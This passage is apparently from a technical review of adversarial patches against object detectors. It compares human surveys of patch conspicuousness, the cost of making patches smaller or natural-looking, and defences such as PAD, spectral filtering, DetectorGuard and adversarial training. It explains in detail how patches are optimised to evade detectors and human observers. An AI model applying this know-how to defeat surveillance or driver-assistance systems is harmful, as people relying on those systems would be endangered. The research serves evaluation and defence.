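| Duan and colleagues | Choices of "natural" | 19.0% (patch) | 80.7% | none reported |
| Lapid and colleagues | Rescaled rating, 0 to 100 | 14.6 (patch) | 72.3 | none reported |
| Lin and colleagues | Votes for "natural" | 2.63% (patch) | 69.29% | 99.99% |
| Irshad and colleagues | Average rating, 1 to 5 | 1.66 (shadow), 2.17 (laser) | 3.66 | 4.17 |

All three patch surveys agree that people find an ordinary optimised patch unnatural. The scores of the natural-looking attacks are harder to interpret.

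Duan and colleagues give no score for unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how far 80.7% falls short of the best possible result. Faint changes of at most 16 levels across the whole object scored 77.3% in the same survey. The 3.4-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to show that the camouflage looked more natural. Still, the scores show that a strong, visible change can look about as natural as a faint one. All these images were made to attack a classifier, and the survey used digital images, not photographs of printed patterns.

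The naturalness scores in the survey by Lapid and colleagues probably run from the worst patch in the set to the best, because one patch scored exactly 0 and another exactly 100. Plain averages would give those scores only if all 40 people gave the lowest rating to one patch and the highest to the other. A score of 72.3 therefore probably doesn't mean that 72.3% of people found a patch natural. Each method contributed only three patches, so a different choice of patches could easily change the ranking. An older method that also uses an image generator averaged 59.6, but its patches ranged from 25 to 100 and included the most natural of all nine.

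The scores from Lin and colleagues seem to rest on even fewer images. With 114 participants, the printed scores almost exactly match 3 votes (2.63%), 16 votes (14.04%) and 79 votes (69.30%), so each score apparently comes from one image. The 99.99% for the real image cannot be an exact share of 114 votes and presumably means that everyone called it natural. Participants first saw examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch, which may have influenced their answers.

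In a separate comparison, on average 80.8% of people preferred a patch by Lin and colleagues to one from the older generator method. The older method received 14.03% of votes for "natural" in Lin and colleagues' main survey but scored 59.6 in the survey by Lapid and colleagues. These two numbers cannot be compared directly because the patches, scales and instructions all differed. The 87.3% that Chen and colleagues report for their patch also needs careful interpretation, because it is probably an average score out of 100 and their surveys had 30 participants each.

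Lapid et al. and Lin et al. both showed people the patch by itself. A clear picture of a dog looks natural on a survey page and perhaps on a T-shirt, but less so in the middle of a stop sign. PAN's results on viewing conditions and choice of picture suggest that a patch's surroundings would affect the ratings.

### When people know what to look for

Recognition tests measure how readily people notice a patch more directly because participants have to find the altered images. In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), participants marked the pictures in which they detected a synthetic patch. Across 102 answer sheets, they marked 93.63% of pictures with the toaster-style patch of Brown and colleagues, 89.90% of those with a patch from another older method and 36.96% of those with the study's own, less conspicuous patch.

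They also flagged 12.15% of the natural images, which contained no patch. This false-alarm rate matters because some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. If people suspect pictures at random at the same rate when they fail to see a patch, the share of the less conspicuous patches that they really detected is

$$\frac{0.3696-0.1215}{1-0.1215}\approx 0.28.$$

The same correction barely changes the figure for the toaster-style patch, which becomes 93%.

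A patch can be almost invisible when an attacker controls the image file. In the *IAP* study (2025), 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds viewed 20 pairs of images, each with a clean picture and an altered one. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither had been altered. They correctly identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs with an ordinary patch, but in only 4.2% of pairs with the study's near-invisible patch. These participants were better prepared than most people and could compare the altered picture with the original, so the low rate is strong evidence that the change was hard to see on screen. However, the printing tests by Duan and colleagues suggest that changes this faint may be lost when a camera captures the patch.

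*SCOOTER* (2025) is a more careful protocol for surveying people about altered images. It mixes real and altered pictures, and participants rate on a five-point scale how sure they are that each was modified. A participant does not necessarily see both versions of the same picture. Six of the 106 images are attention checks, and the researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more. This protocol would fix the missing baselines and careless answers in several patch surveys, but its participants still know that some images are altered.

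### Would a driver take over?

Two studies of driver-assistance systems asked participants how they would act. One of them, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), used patches on the road surface to mislead a system that keeps a car in its lane. Participants looked at frames from the drive and said for each one whether they would take over to avoid danger. Even with the most visible patches, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack began to take effect.

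Some of these people reacted simply because there was a patch on the road. With the two faintest patterns, the take-over rates 2.5 and 3 seconds before the attack succeeded were below 15%, about the same as for a road patch with no adversarial pattern. The study argues that real rates would be even lower, since a patch on a motorway is farther away and harder to see. However, a person who sees the road continuously might react to something that looks harmless in a single frame.

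*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) used videos on a driver-assistance monitor and asked participants whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. It concludes that the fainter patches were almost imperceptible to drivers. This attack alters the camera's picture, so a driver could see the patch only on the monitor. The question also prompted participants to look for something wrong. In both studies, participants said what they expected they would do, and real drivers may be slower or more distracted.

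### Seen, but unremarkable

A pattern can look odd without making people suspicious, because they are used to loud shirts and to stickers and graffiti on street signs. Wang and colleagues argue on this basis that people accept a painted design on a car more readily than a meaningless distortion. The damage on Irshad and colleagues' worn road signs is plainly visible, but the signs were rated 3.66, only half a point below real ones. Someone who saw such a sign would probably think it needed replacing.

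Even an alert guard would have trouble acting on suspicion alone, because real attacks are presumably rare. Imagine that one visitor in 10,000 wears an adversarial patch, and that a guard spots patches and raises false alarms at the rates found for the toaster-style patch and the natural images. The chance that a suspected visitor really wears a patch is then

$$\frac{0.9363}{0.9363 + 9{,}999 \times 0.1215}\approx 0.0008,$$

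or about 1 in 1,300. A guard who had received no warning would raise far fewer false alarms, but would also miss more patches.

Many cameras have no one watching the feed. A detector that counts shoppers or triggers an alarm passes its output to other software, and a person may look at the recording only after something has gone wrong. Until then, a conspicuous patch is little disadvantage to the attacker, although it leaves visible evidence in the recording.

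## What does an attacker lose by making the patch smaller or more natural?

An attacker who expects someone to watch the camera's feed may want a smaller patch, or one that resembles an ordinary picture. Both changes usually weaken the attack. In digital tests on photographs of pedestrians, making the patch look natural has usually raised the detector's average precision by fewer than 15 points, and on a few detectors not at all. Shrinking the patch can raise it far more. In one test, halving the patch's size relative to the person raised mAP from 6.5 to 59.

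### Adding appearance to the loss

The loss that Thys and colleagues used has no term for what the patch looks like. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, add one and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + \lambda L_{\text{sim}}, \qquad L_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\lVert t(P) - t(S)\rVert^2.$$

*L*_obj is the attack loss, here the average object confidence of five YOLO models. *L*_nps and *L*_tv are the earlier penalties for unprintable colours and roughness. *L*_sim is the sum of squared pixel differences between the patch *P* and a chosen picture *S*, such as a sunflower, after both undergo the same random rotation, flip or crop *t*. The weights α, β and λ set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for each property.

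No such restriction can improve the best possible attack. Let *V* be the set of all patches with valid colours and *N* the smaller set that also looks natural. Then

$$\min_{P\in N} L_{\text{obj}}(P) \;\ge\; \min_{P\in V} L_{\text{obj}}(P),$$

because the best natural patch also belongs to *V*. A penalty acts as a softer limit. If *P*₁ minimises the total loss at one value of λ and *P*₂ at a higher value, then *P*₂ is at least as similar to the picture, and the rest of its loss is at least as high.

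The guarantee holds only for the true optimum, which attackers rarely find. When an attacker's search is limited, a restriction can help by leaving fewer numbers to adjust, which is how Lapid and colleagues saved queries. It can also steer the search away from poor local optima.

In a single known picture, a large patch can do everything a small one can, because its outer part can copy the original pixels. A universal patch can't copy every picture it will cover, so a larger one isn't guaranteed to do as well as a smaller one, though larger patches nearly always do better in practice.

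### How much size is worth

Liu and colleagues expected small patches to be harder to detect and large ones to do more damage. They tested patches 20, 40 and 80 pixels wide, and the detector scored 0.38, 0.36 and 0.29 mAP respectively. The largest patch has sixteen times the area of the smallest, but it lowered the score by only 0.09 more.

These scores are too close to zero to show how much patch size matters. The VOC 2007 rule gives a class a score of 9.09 for little more than one correct box, and one such score adds 0.45 points to the average over twenty classes, five times the gap between the scores for the largest and smallest patches. DPatch also leaves pixel values unrestricted, so a small patch can make up for lost area with extra contrast, which a printed patch cannot do.

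Size mattered much more when Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, pasted patches meant for T-shirts onto pedestrians. As the patches shrank from 0.6 of the size of the person's box to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, Tiny-YOLOv3's mAP rose from 6.54 to 15.44, 37.20 and 58.98. Larger patches also hide more of the person, which may account for part of the difference, but they report no results for plain patches of the same sizes. PatchBandit's fixed 80-pixel patches likewise succeeded less often than its 160-pixel ones.

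The experiments in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* enlarged each patch until the detector missed a chosen person in a COCO photograph. The table gives the average patch area the attacks needed, as a share of the person's bounding box.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, in the corner | 96.70% | 39.07% | 43.89% |
| Thys and colleagues' patch, at the centre | 18.57% | 7.17% | 8.17% |
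| Four patches at fixed places on the person | 12.82% | 9.59% | 6.96% |
| Low-detectability patch | 9.36% | 6.39% | 5.61% |

Against Faster R-CNN, the corner patch had to be almost as large as the person. According to the study, this is because a small corner patch lies outside the part of the picture that affects the person's box. This differs sharply from DPatch's 20-pixel result, although the study replaced the false label with a loss that lowers the top class score.

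### Shrinking and spreading the altered area

The low-detectability patch in the last row consists of up to ten soft-edged rectangles. The attack adjusts their positions, shapes and texture while penalising their total area and the strength of the change. Most of the reduction in area comes from moving and reshaping the rectangles. Against Faster R-CNN, the patch needed 9.36% of the person's area, compared with 17.70% for a version with one patch in a fixed place. Using five rectangles raised the area to 15.8%, while using fifteen lowered it only to 9.31%.

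The patch is called low-detectable because software has more trouble recognising it. A simple classifier trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones was right 73.1% of the time for this patch on Faster R-CNN, 87.5% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 97.2% for DPatch, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing the texture penalty did not raise the success rate, which stayed at 63.61% for patches under a tenth of the person's area. But the comparison reused the regions where the fainter patches had already worked, so it could not test whether a bolder texture would have needed less space.

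*DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020) instead spreads the change across each object in thin stars or grids. It was designed for a competition that let attackers alter at most 2% of a picture's pixels. An attack succeeded only if every detection box in the picture disappeared. Against YOLOv4, a grid with two lines in each direction succeeded on every picture while altering 0.87% of the pixels, about as many as a single 47-pixel square in the 500 by 500 pixel images. Against Faster R-CNN, the same grid succeeded on only 61.5% of pictures, and a grid with three lines in each direction succeeded on 86.5% while altering 1.47% of the pixels.

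Wu and colleagues reason that thin lines reach more of the network's features for each pixel changed. They did not test solid squares of equal area, so the benefit of spreading out the changed pixels remains unmeasured. A grid of bright lines over a person is easy to see even if it uses few pixels, and a distant camera would blur it. Like the low-detectability patch, these grids existed only in image files, and each was made for a single picture.

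### Patches from an image generator

An attacker can also search only among pictures that an image generator produces, as Lapid and colleagues did with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). With access to the detector's gradients, the attacker can trace the loss back through the patch *g*(*z*) to *z*, the latent vector that produced it:

$$\nabla_z L = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_P L.$$

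Backpropagating through the generator keeps only the part of the pixel gradient that a change in the input vector *z* can produce. Because *z* has 120 numbers and a 128 by 128 pixel patch has 49,152 colour values, the attacker cannot make most of the possible changes to the pixels.

Attackers limit the size of the vector *z* to keep the patch natural, because the generator was trained mostly on vectors near zero and tends to produce strange pictures from vectors far from zero. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests on Tiny-YOLOv3, a strict limit of 1 left the detector at 23.43 mAP, while a loose limit of 100 left it at 13.21 but produced visibly unrealistic patches.

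Lapid and colleagues ran two white-box attacks on the same detectors. The attack by Thys and colleagues has no appearance term, and the one Hu and colleagues published in 2021 uses a generator. The table gives the detectors' average precision (AP) for people.

| Patch | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Thys and colleagues | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |
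| Hu and colleagues | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |

The natural-looking patch was 3 to 11 points weaker on the three YOLO models but 8 points stronger on SSD-L. An unrestricted search could in principle have found that stronger patch, since every picture from the generator is also a grid of pixels. On SSD-L, the attack of Thys and colleagues probably either stopped at a poorer local optimum or was kept from a better patch by its penalties for roughness and unprintable colours.

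Lapid and colleagues' black-box attack shows a similar trade-off. Doubling the weight of the term that keeps its patches recognisable made them weaker in 16 of 20 comparisons. The attack's best result on each detector worsened by 2 to 6 points.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, so they can turn pure noise into a new picture in steps, guided by a text prompt. Lin and colleagues used one to keep a patch natural while they optimised it. At each iteration they added some noise to the patch, used the model to remove it under a prompt such as "dog", and adjusted the patch according to the detector's response. When they added too much noise, the model produced attractive pictures but lost the changes made for the attack.

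Dropping the prompt after the first picture made the patch lose its natural look and barely strengthened the attack. The patch reduced Tiny-YOLOv4 to 8.21 mAP without the prompt and to 8.45 with "dog". A "car" patch reduced it to 7.75, so the choice of subject mattered more than whether the prompt was kept.

Lin and colleagues also tested two control patches on nine detectors. The average mAP was 72.78 with random noise and 66.21 with a generated picture that they had not optimised. Each detector's own output on clean images counts as 100, so placing an unoptimised picture on a person causes about a third of the possible damage.

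### Steering pixels towards a chosen picture

Zhou and colleagues, like Guesmi and colleagues, change the pixels directly instead of using a generator, and the similarity term makes the patch look more like a picture. Because every pixel can change, the attacker can choose how much resemblance to trade for attack strength.

Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off on eight detectors. With no similarity term, their patch left an average of 25.35 mAP. The average was 32.30 with the term's weight, λ, at 1, and 39.69 with λ at 3. The chosen picture, unoptimised, left 65.70. The average does not rise at every step. For example, it falls from 34.39 to 33.13 between λ = 1.5 and λ = 1.75, as one would expect from a search that finds only local optima. Zhou and colleagues settled on λ = 2.5, which left 36.63, after asking 20 people which patches looked natural. However, their main comparison with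 other attacks may overstate the method's strength, because the patch in it averages 32.19, the score they list for λ = 1.25.

Guesmi and colleagues measure similarity by the angle between the patch and the picture, treating each as a list of pixel values. Without this similarity term, their patch became conspicuous noise and reduced Tiny-YOLOv3 to 2.54 mAP, compared with 6.54 with the term. The choice of picture again mattered more than the term. The mAP was 6.54 with a patch resembling a dog, 18.43 with a bicycle and 42.67 with a cat. The researchers do not know why some pictures work so much better.

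The next table combines results from Guesmi and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues, who used the same pedestrian photographs and scoring. Each natural-looking patch was optimised on the detector in its column.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Tiny-YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture without optimisation | 62.74 | 71.15 | 65.60 | 63.55 | 63.84 |
| Thys and colleagues | 2.68 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 |
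| GAN (Hu and colleagues) | 12.06 | 34.93 | 10.02 | 22.63 | 8.67 |
| Diffusion model | 11.62 | 28.53 | 8.31 | 14.47 | 8.45 |
| Pixels steered towards a dog | 19.51 | 32.63 | 6.54 | 24.65 | 16.98 |

The diffusion patches come closest to the unnatural patch in strength. They lose at most 9 points, and nothing on Tiny-YOLOv3, while the steered patches lose up to 17 points.

Zhou and colleagues found the unnatural patch much less effective, leaving YOLOv4 at 58.74 mAP rather than 12.89. Lin and colleagues describe the patch as made on YOLOv2 alone, but the lower figures may come from separate patches for each detector, or from larger ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that their own natural-looking patch transfers much better than that of Thys and colleagues, but it had the advantage of training on five detectors. The same training without the similarity term produced an even stronger patch.

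### Creases, noise and rotation

Guesmi and colleagues argue that a GAN has too little freedom to cope with creased cloth, noise and rotation all at once. When they applied these changes, Tiny-YOLOv3's mAP with Hu and colleagues' GAN patch rose from 10.02 to 69.20, so the patch did no better than an ordinary picture. With Guesmi and colleagues' own patch, mAP rose only from 6.54 to 15.44. On Faster R-CNN, it rose from 42.47 to 75.1 with the GAN patch and from 19.19 to 30.60 with theirs.

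That comparison is uneven, because their own patch was trained on simulated creases and the GAN patch was not. In another experiment they trained GAN patches with noise, rotation and creases. The score then rose from 13.21 to 21.53 with the loose limit on the latent vector, and from 23.43 to 29.82 with the strict one. These losses of 6 to 8 points are no worse than the 9 points their own patch lost. The objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. A GAN patch can be trained to withstand these changes, but it starts out weaker if it has to look natural.

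Their method may also have benefited from a larger patch. The scores 6.54 and 15.44 appear again in their size test, for patches at 0.6 and 0.5 of the person's box, and they state that 0.5 corresponds to the size Hu and colleagues used. If their main result used the 0.6 patch, the two methods were not compared at the same patch size.

The GAN patch worked better on real T-shirts than with simulated creases. Lin and colleagues filmed two people walking roughly two metres from the camera in shirts with printed patches. Tiny-YOLOv4 scored 25.00 mAP indoors and 33.21 outdoors against Hu and colleagues' GAN patch, and 21.21 and 27.45 against the diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues give no score for a plain shirt.

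Natural-looking patches can fool a detector more often than an unnatural one when photographed. Zhou and colleagues displayed patches on an iPad held to a volunteer's chest and photographed them from 1 to 4 metres away and at angles of up to 90 degrees. Their two natural-looking patches fooled YOLOv2 in 22.60% and 26.33% of photographs, compared with 13.57% for the unnatural patch from Thys and colleagues and 5.03% for an ordinary picture. They did not photograph a version of their own patch made without the similarity term, so the test does not isolate the effect of looking natural.

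### Faint patches in 2025 and 2026

The detector results above date mostly from 2023 or earlier. In the 2026 PatchBandit experiments, which used three detectors and digital images, a penalty on appearance changed the success rate by about one point at most. Either the patch could be made to look better with little loss of success in that setting, or the penalty was too weak to have much effect.

The strongest recent result concerns classifiers and face recognition. *IAP* describes patches that people seldom noticed but that made four ImageNet classifiers label 99.1% to 99.6% of pictures as "toaster". The method concentrates its changes where the picture's own texture hides them and preserves each pixel's hue. This worked better than limiting every pixel's change to 16 brightness levels, which reduced success on one classifier to 70.5%. How much an attacker loses therefore depends on how well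 the restriction matches human vision, as well as on how strict it is.

An attacker has to choose between a small patch and a faint one, because a faint patch needs more area. The faint patches each covered 14% of the picture, equivalent to a 156-pixel square in the 416-pixel images common in detector tests. Larger patches were both more effective and harder to see, since each pixel had to change less.

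These patches were each made for a single picture, with full access to the model. An adapted version of the attack, which lacked that access and was limited to 12,000 queries, made five classifiers mislabel 89% to 97% of pictures, but it could not control which false label they gave. Printed copies succeeded 70% of the time on average, so some of the effect can survive being photographed. But *IAP* did not test the patches on detectors, which are harder to fool because they use many overlapping boxes.

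## Can software find the patch?

Software can find or neutralise most known patches if the attacker made them without considering the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared defences on photographs of pedestrians. Across eleven detectors, average precision for detecting people was 30.74 with the patches and no defence, and the three best defences raised it to about 76. Protection is often much weaker when the attacker designs the patch to defeat the defence.

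### What gives a patch away

Most optimised patches have more contrast and fine detail than their surroundings. An early defence called LGS therefore smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Pixels also differ sharply at real edges and in real textures, so LGS can blur the outline of a building. It can also leave a natural-looking patch unchanged.

A patch tends to produce unusually large values inside the detector, and some defences clip these values. Others, designed for classifiers, use sensitivity maps to find and mask the pixels that most affect the output. These maps are harder to use with detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them.

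A false label may also clash with the rest of the scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a stop sign that Faster R-CNN mistakes for a speed limit sign, even though the sign stands beside a zebra crossing. Their system describes each proposed region by its own features and its relations to the other regions and the whole scene. For each class, a small network called an autoencoder learns from clean pictures to compress and rebuild these descriptions. If the autoencoder for the predicted class rebuilds a new description badly, the system flags the region. This check depends on context, which Saha and colleagues tried to make detectors rely on less.

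The check caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified, while flagging 0.1% of clean regions. It caught 74% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 93% at 10%. Faster R-CNN may propose 300 regions per picture, so even a 0.1% rate would mean a false alarm in roughly every third picture. Li and colleagues show a case in which an altered horse led the system to flag an unaltered person, though they say this was rare. They made the alterations to fool the detector alone, so the results do not cover an attacker who also tries to fool the check.

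### Removing a patch without having seen one before

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that needs no examples of patches. It relies on two clues that arise because a patch comes from outside the scene around it.

One clue is that the surroundings reveal little about what is in the patch. PAD slides a window over the picture and compares each window *A* with each of its four neighbours *B* using their mutual information,

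$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where *p* gives the frequency of pixel values *a* and *b*, separately or together. The result is zero if knowing one window says nothing about the other, so a patch should score low. The published formulas, however, use the average score directly as a heat value and then keep the highest values. Either the description leaves out a step that reverses the scale, or the map responds to something else, such as dense texture.

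The other clue is a difference in image quality. PAD compresses the photograph again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. At a setting close to the photograph's own quality, a patch pasted in from another source changes more than the rest of the photograph, which barely changes.

PAD then proceeds as follows:

1. It scales the two heat maps to the same range and averages them.
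2. It keeps the highest fifth of the values, removes isolated dots and fills small gaps.
3. A general-purpose segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides the picture into regions with precise outlines.
4. PAD blacks out every region that lies more than half inside the remaining hot area, and passes the picture to the detector.

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on 288 pedestrian photographs with eleven patches: two sizes of DPatch, three printable patches from Thys and colleagues, and six natural-looking ones from Hu and colleagues' image generator. Each cell gives the average mAP without PAD and then with it.

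| Patches | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1, 96.1 | 96.4, 96.1 | 95.7, 96.2 |
| DPatch | 28.2, 96.3 | 65.5, 96.6 | 44.4, 93.5 |
| Printable | 55.9, 87.1 | 61.9, 88.5 | 38.4, 84.1 |
| Natural-looking | 65.2, 83.5 | 61.5, 86.0 | 34.8, 62.9 |

DPatch was the easiest case because it was in the top left corner, where masking it with a black square rarely hides anyone, and it was trained for only 200 iterations, a thousandth of the number Liu and colleagues used. The other patches were on the pedestrians, so even a perfect mask would have covered part of each person.

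Compression is a weaker clue for printed patches, because the camera records the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and expect mutual information to matter more with them. PAD still reduced the attack's success rate to 2.27% on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches that make a detector report objects that do not exist. A rival defence trained on APRICOT photographs achieved almost the same rate.

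### Measuring contrast at several scales

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong contrast using wavelets, which measure detail at each place and scale separately. Their filter turns the picture grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, it computes

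$$F = \sqrt{h^2+v^2+g^2},$$

$$h = \tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad v = \tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad g = \tfrac12(a+d-b-c).$$

*F* is zero in a flat area and 0.6 in vertical stripes one pixel wide whose brightness alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. The filter averages *F* over neighbouring blocks and marks places where the average exceeds 0.17. It then merges each block into a single value and repeats the calculation twice, with a proportionally higher threshold, to find coarser patterns. Finally, it blurs everything it marked at any scale.

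The coarser passes can blur a small, distant person completely, because the person's outline counts as detail at that scale. So the system runs the detector on four versions of the picture, from unfiltered to fully filtered, and merges the resulting boxes.

An attacker can try to evade the filter by using less contrast, so Zhang and colleagues pair the filter with a detector trained on pictures with faint noise, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. They prove that changes this faint always produce small wavelet values. The defence would need the converse, that small wavelet values always mean faint changes. This is false, because a plain black square changes the picture a great deal but has no detail inside it. The case for the combination therefore rests on experiments.

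In those experiments the attacker knew the defence and had full access to it. Each cell gives AP for people, first with the noise-trained detector alone and then with the filter added. The last two rows use patterns that cover whole garments.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0, 96.1 | 93.9, 94.8 | 66.3, 64.7 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 55.5, 88.0 | 30.5, 77.5 | 38.3, 60.5 |
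| Larger patch on a T-shirt | 9.6, 62.0 | 7.2, 49.0 | 43.5, 50.4 |
| AdvTexture, a repeating pattern | 29.1, 70.1 | 30.1, 66.6 | 57.4, 67.3 |
| Adversarial camouflage | 39.6, 54.6 | 18.3, 31.8 | 51.4, 53.1 |

The filter helped in every case, but least against camouflage, which has low contrast because its colours are limited. Zhang and colleagues report a 10.15-point lead over earlier defences on YOLOv8. But in their own results, LGS with the same noise training averaged 53.1, against 57.8 for the new method, a lead of under five points. Against camouflage on YOLOv8, LGS did better, at 60.4.

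### What a certificate covers

A strong result against known attacks does not rule out a better attack. *DetectorGuard* offers a proof instead, though only for some objects and only against patches that hide them. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where there are objects of any kind. Each feature in the second network depends on an area only 33 pixels wide, so a small patch cannot reach many of them. Along each side, the number it can affect is at most

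$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil,$$

where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the receptive field and *s* the spacing between features in pixels. With *p* = 32, *r* = 33 and *s* = 8 this is 8, so the patch can corrupt at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 by 416 picture.

The system raises an alert if the second network finds a cluster of evidence for an object where the detector has drawn no box. It keeps every box the detector draws, even without the second network's support, because that network misses many objects and its mistakes would otherwise spoil the results on clean pictures.

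The proof starts from an object that the detector finds in the clean picture. For every possible patch position, it sets the evidence that the patch could affect to zero, the lowest value the network allows. If a large enough cluster of evidence always remains inside the object's box, no single patch of that size can hide the object without causing an alert, whatever its pattern and however much the attacker knows. The system may still detect only part of the object, or raise the alert and detect nothing.

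The table gives the share of objects with such a certificate against a 32 by 32 pixel patch, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. A patch counts as close if it is within about 64 pixels of the object.

| Position of the patch | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.6% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Close to the object | 18.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Over the object | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

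An object without a certificate is not necessarily easy to hide, because it fails certification if even one patch position might work in the worst case. Many objects are also smaller than the patch, which covers 0.6% of a square picture; 44.5% of COCO objects cover less than that. Large objects are certified more often, and about 60% of the dogs in Pascal VOC have a certificate against close patches. Most objects, though, have no guarantee, especially when the attacker can put the patch on the object.

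### Training on patched pictures

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, so nothing has to locate the patch. *PBCAT* trains the detector on pictures in which about half of the objects carry a randomly placed patch and faint noise covers the whole picture. This raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 37.3 to 77.6 against the patch of Thys and colleagues, and from almost zero to 60.2 and 56.4 against the two clothing patterns, even though the attackers had full access to the trained model. On clean pedestrian photographs, AP fell from 96.2 to 95.4.

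Most of the improvement came from the faint noise. A detector trained with patches alone scored 35.4 against the same patch, slightly worse than one with ordinary training. Adding the noise raised this to 72.8, and keeping only the most sensitive parts of each training patch raised it to 77.6. Doubling the width of the training patches made the results worse, possibly because they then destroyed too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

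The gains varied between detectors. Against the patch by Thys and colleagues, AP rose from 2.4 to 56.3 on DN-DETR, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 on FCOS. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics cards. The YOLO family was left out because no suitable pretrained networks existed for it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Older methods that locate and remove patches lose most of their effectiveness once an attacker designs the patch to evade them. The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. SAC outlines patches with a trained segmentation network, Jedi flags areas with unusually varied pixel values, and NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. The *PBCAT* figures come from that paper's experiments, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

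| Defence | No attack | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jedi | 92.7 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Spectral filter alone | 96.3 | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| *PBCAT* | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Spectral filter and noise training | 96.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

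Tests with ready-made patches can overstate how well a defence works, as NAPGuard's results show. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, NAPGuard raised Faster R-CNN's average AP from 46.37 to 85.81 against patches that weren't designed to evade it. Against an attacker who knew about NAPGuard, it was only ten points better than no defence, though the two tests used different sets of patches.

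The two defences that held up best both include adversarial training. The same laboratory developed both defences and designed the attacks on them, so other groups may still find stronger attacks. The comparison does not include PAD. According to the benchmark, defences based on general properties of patches, like PAD, resist informed attackers relatively well, as do defences that use complex or randomised models.

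### Natural-looking patches and several at once

Natural-looking patches are harder to locate. In tests on Faster R-CNN, PAD covered at least half of the patch in every picture with DPatch, in 65% to 86% of pictures with printable patches, and in 31% to 81% of pictures with natural-looking ones. SAC, trained on noisy patches, found fewer than 2% of the patches for five of the six natural-looking designs.

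The benchmark attributes the difficulty to the patches' data distribution, meaning how they differ from the patches a defence was built around, rather than to their lack of fine detail. Adding the benchmark's more varied patches to the training data improved existing defences by 15.09 points of AP. Faster R-CNN also performed well with the newer defences, keeping at least 89.6 AP against five natural-looking patches with the spectral filter and noise training, and 86.3 with *PBCAT*'s training. However, the attackers had not designed these patches to defeat either defence.

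PAD can in principle handle several patches, because it blacks out every suspicious region. Multiple patches are a bigger problem for certificates. A small trial of *DetectorGuard* with an error-free simulated detector replaced one 32-pixel patch with two 24-pixel patches of about the same total area. The certified share of objects fell from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches over the object and from 22.4% to 18.6% for close ones, and stayed at 27.3% for distant ones. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues showed with image classifiers that a certificate assuming one compact patch does not cover a scattered one, and that even a wrong answer can be certified.

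### False alarms and running time

Like a patch, a harmless poster is often colourful and has little to do with the wall behind it. PAD hardly changed mAP on clean photographs, which is encouraging, but that score covers only pedestrians, so it would stay the same if PAD blacked out a shop sign or an advertisement.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their filter may blur a bold print on a T-shirt, but they consider this unimportant because the print does not help a detector find the person. The unchanged AP on clean pedestrian photographs supports them, though they do not measure how often the filter blurs such prints. Their argument is weaker for objects that a detector recognises by their markings, such as road signs. On COCO, which has 80 classes, the filter lowered the strict mAP from 37.4 to 34.9.

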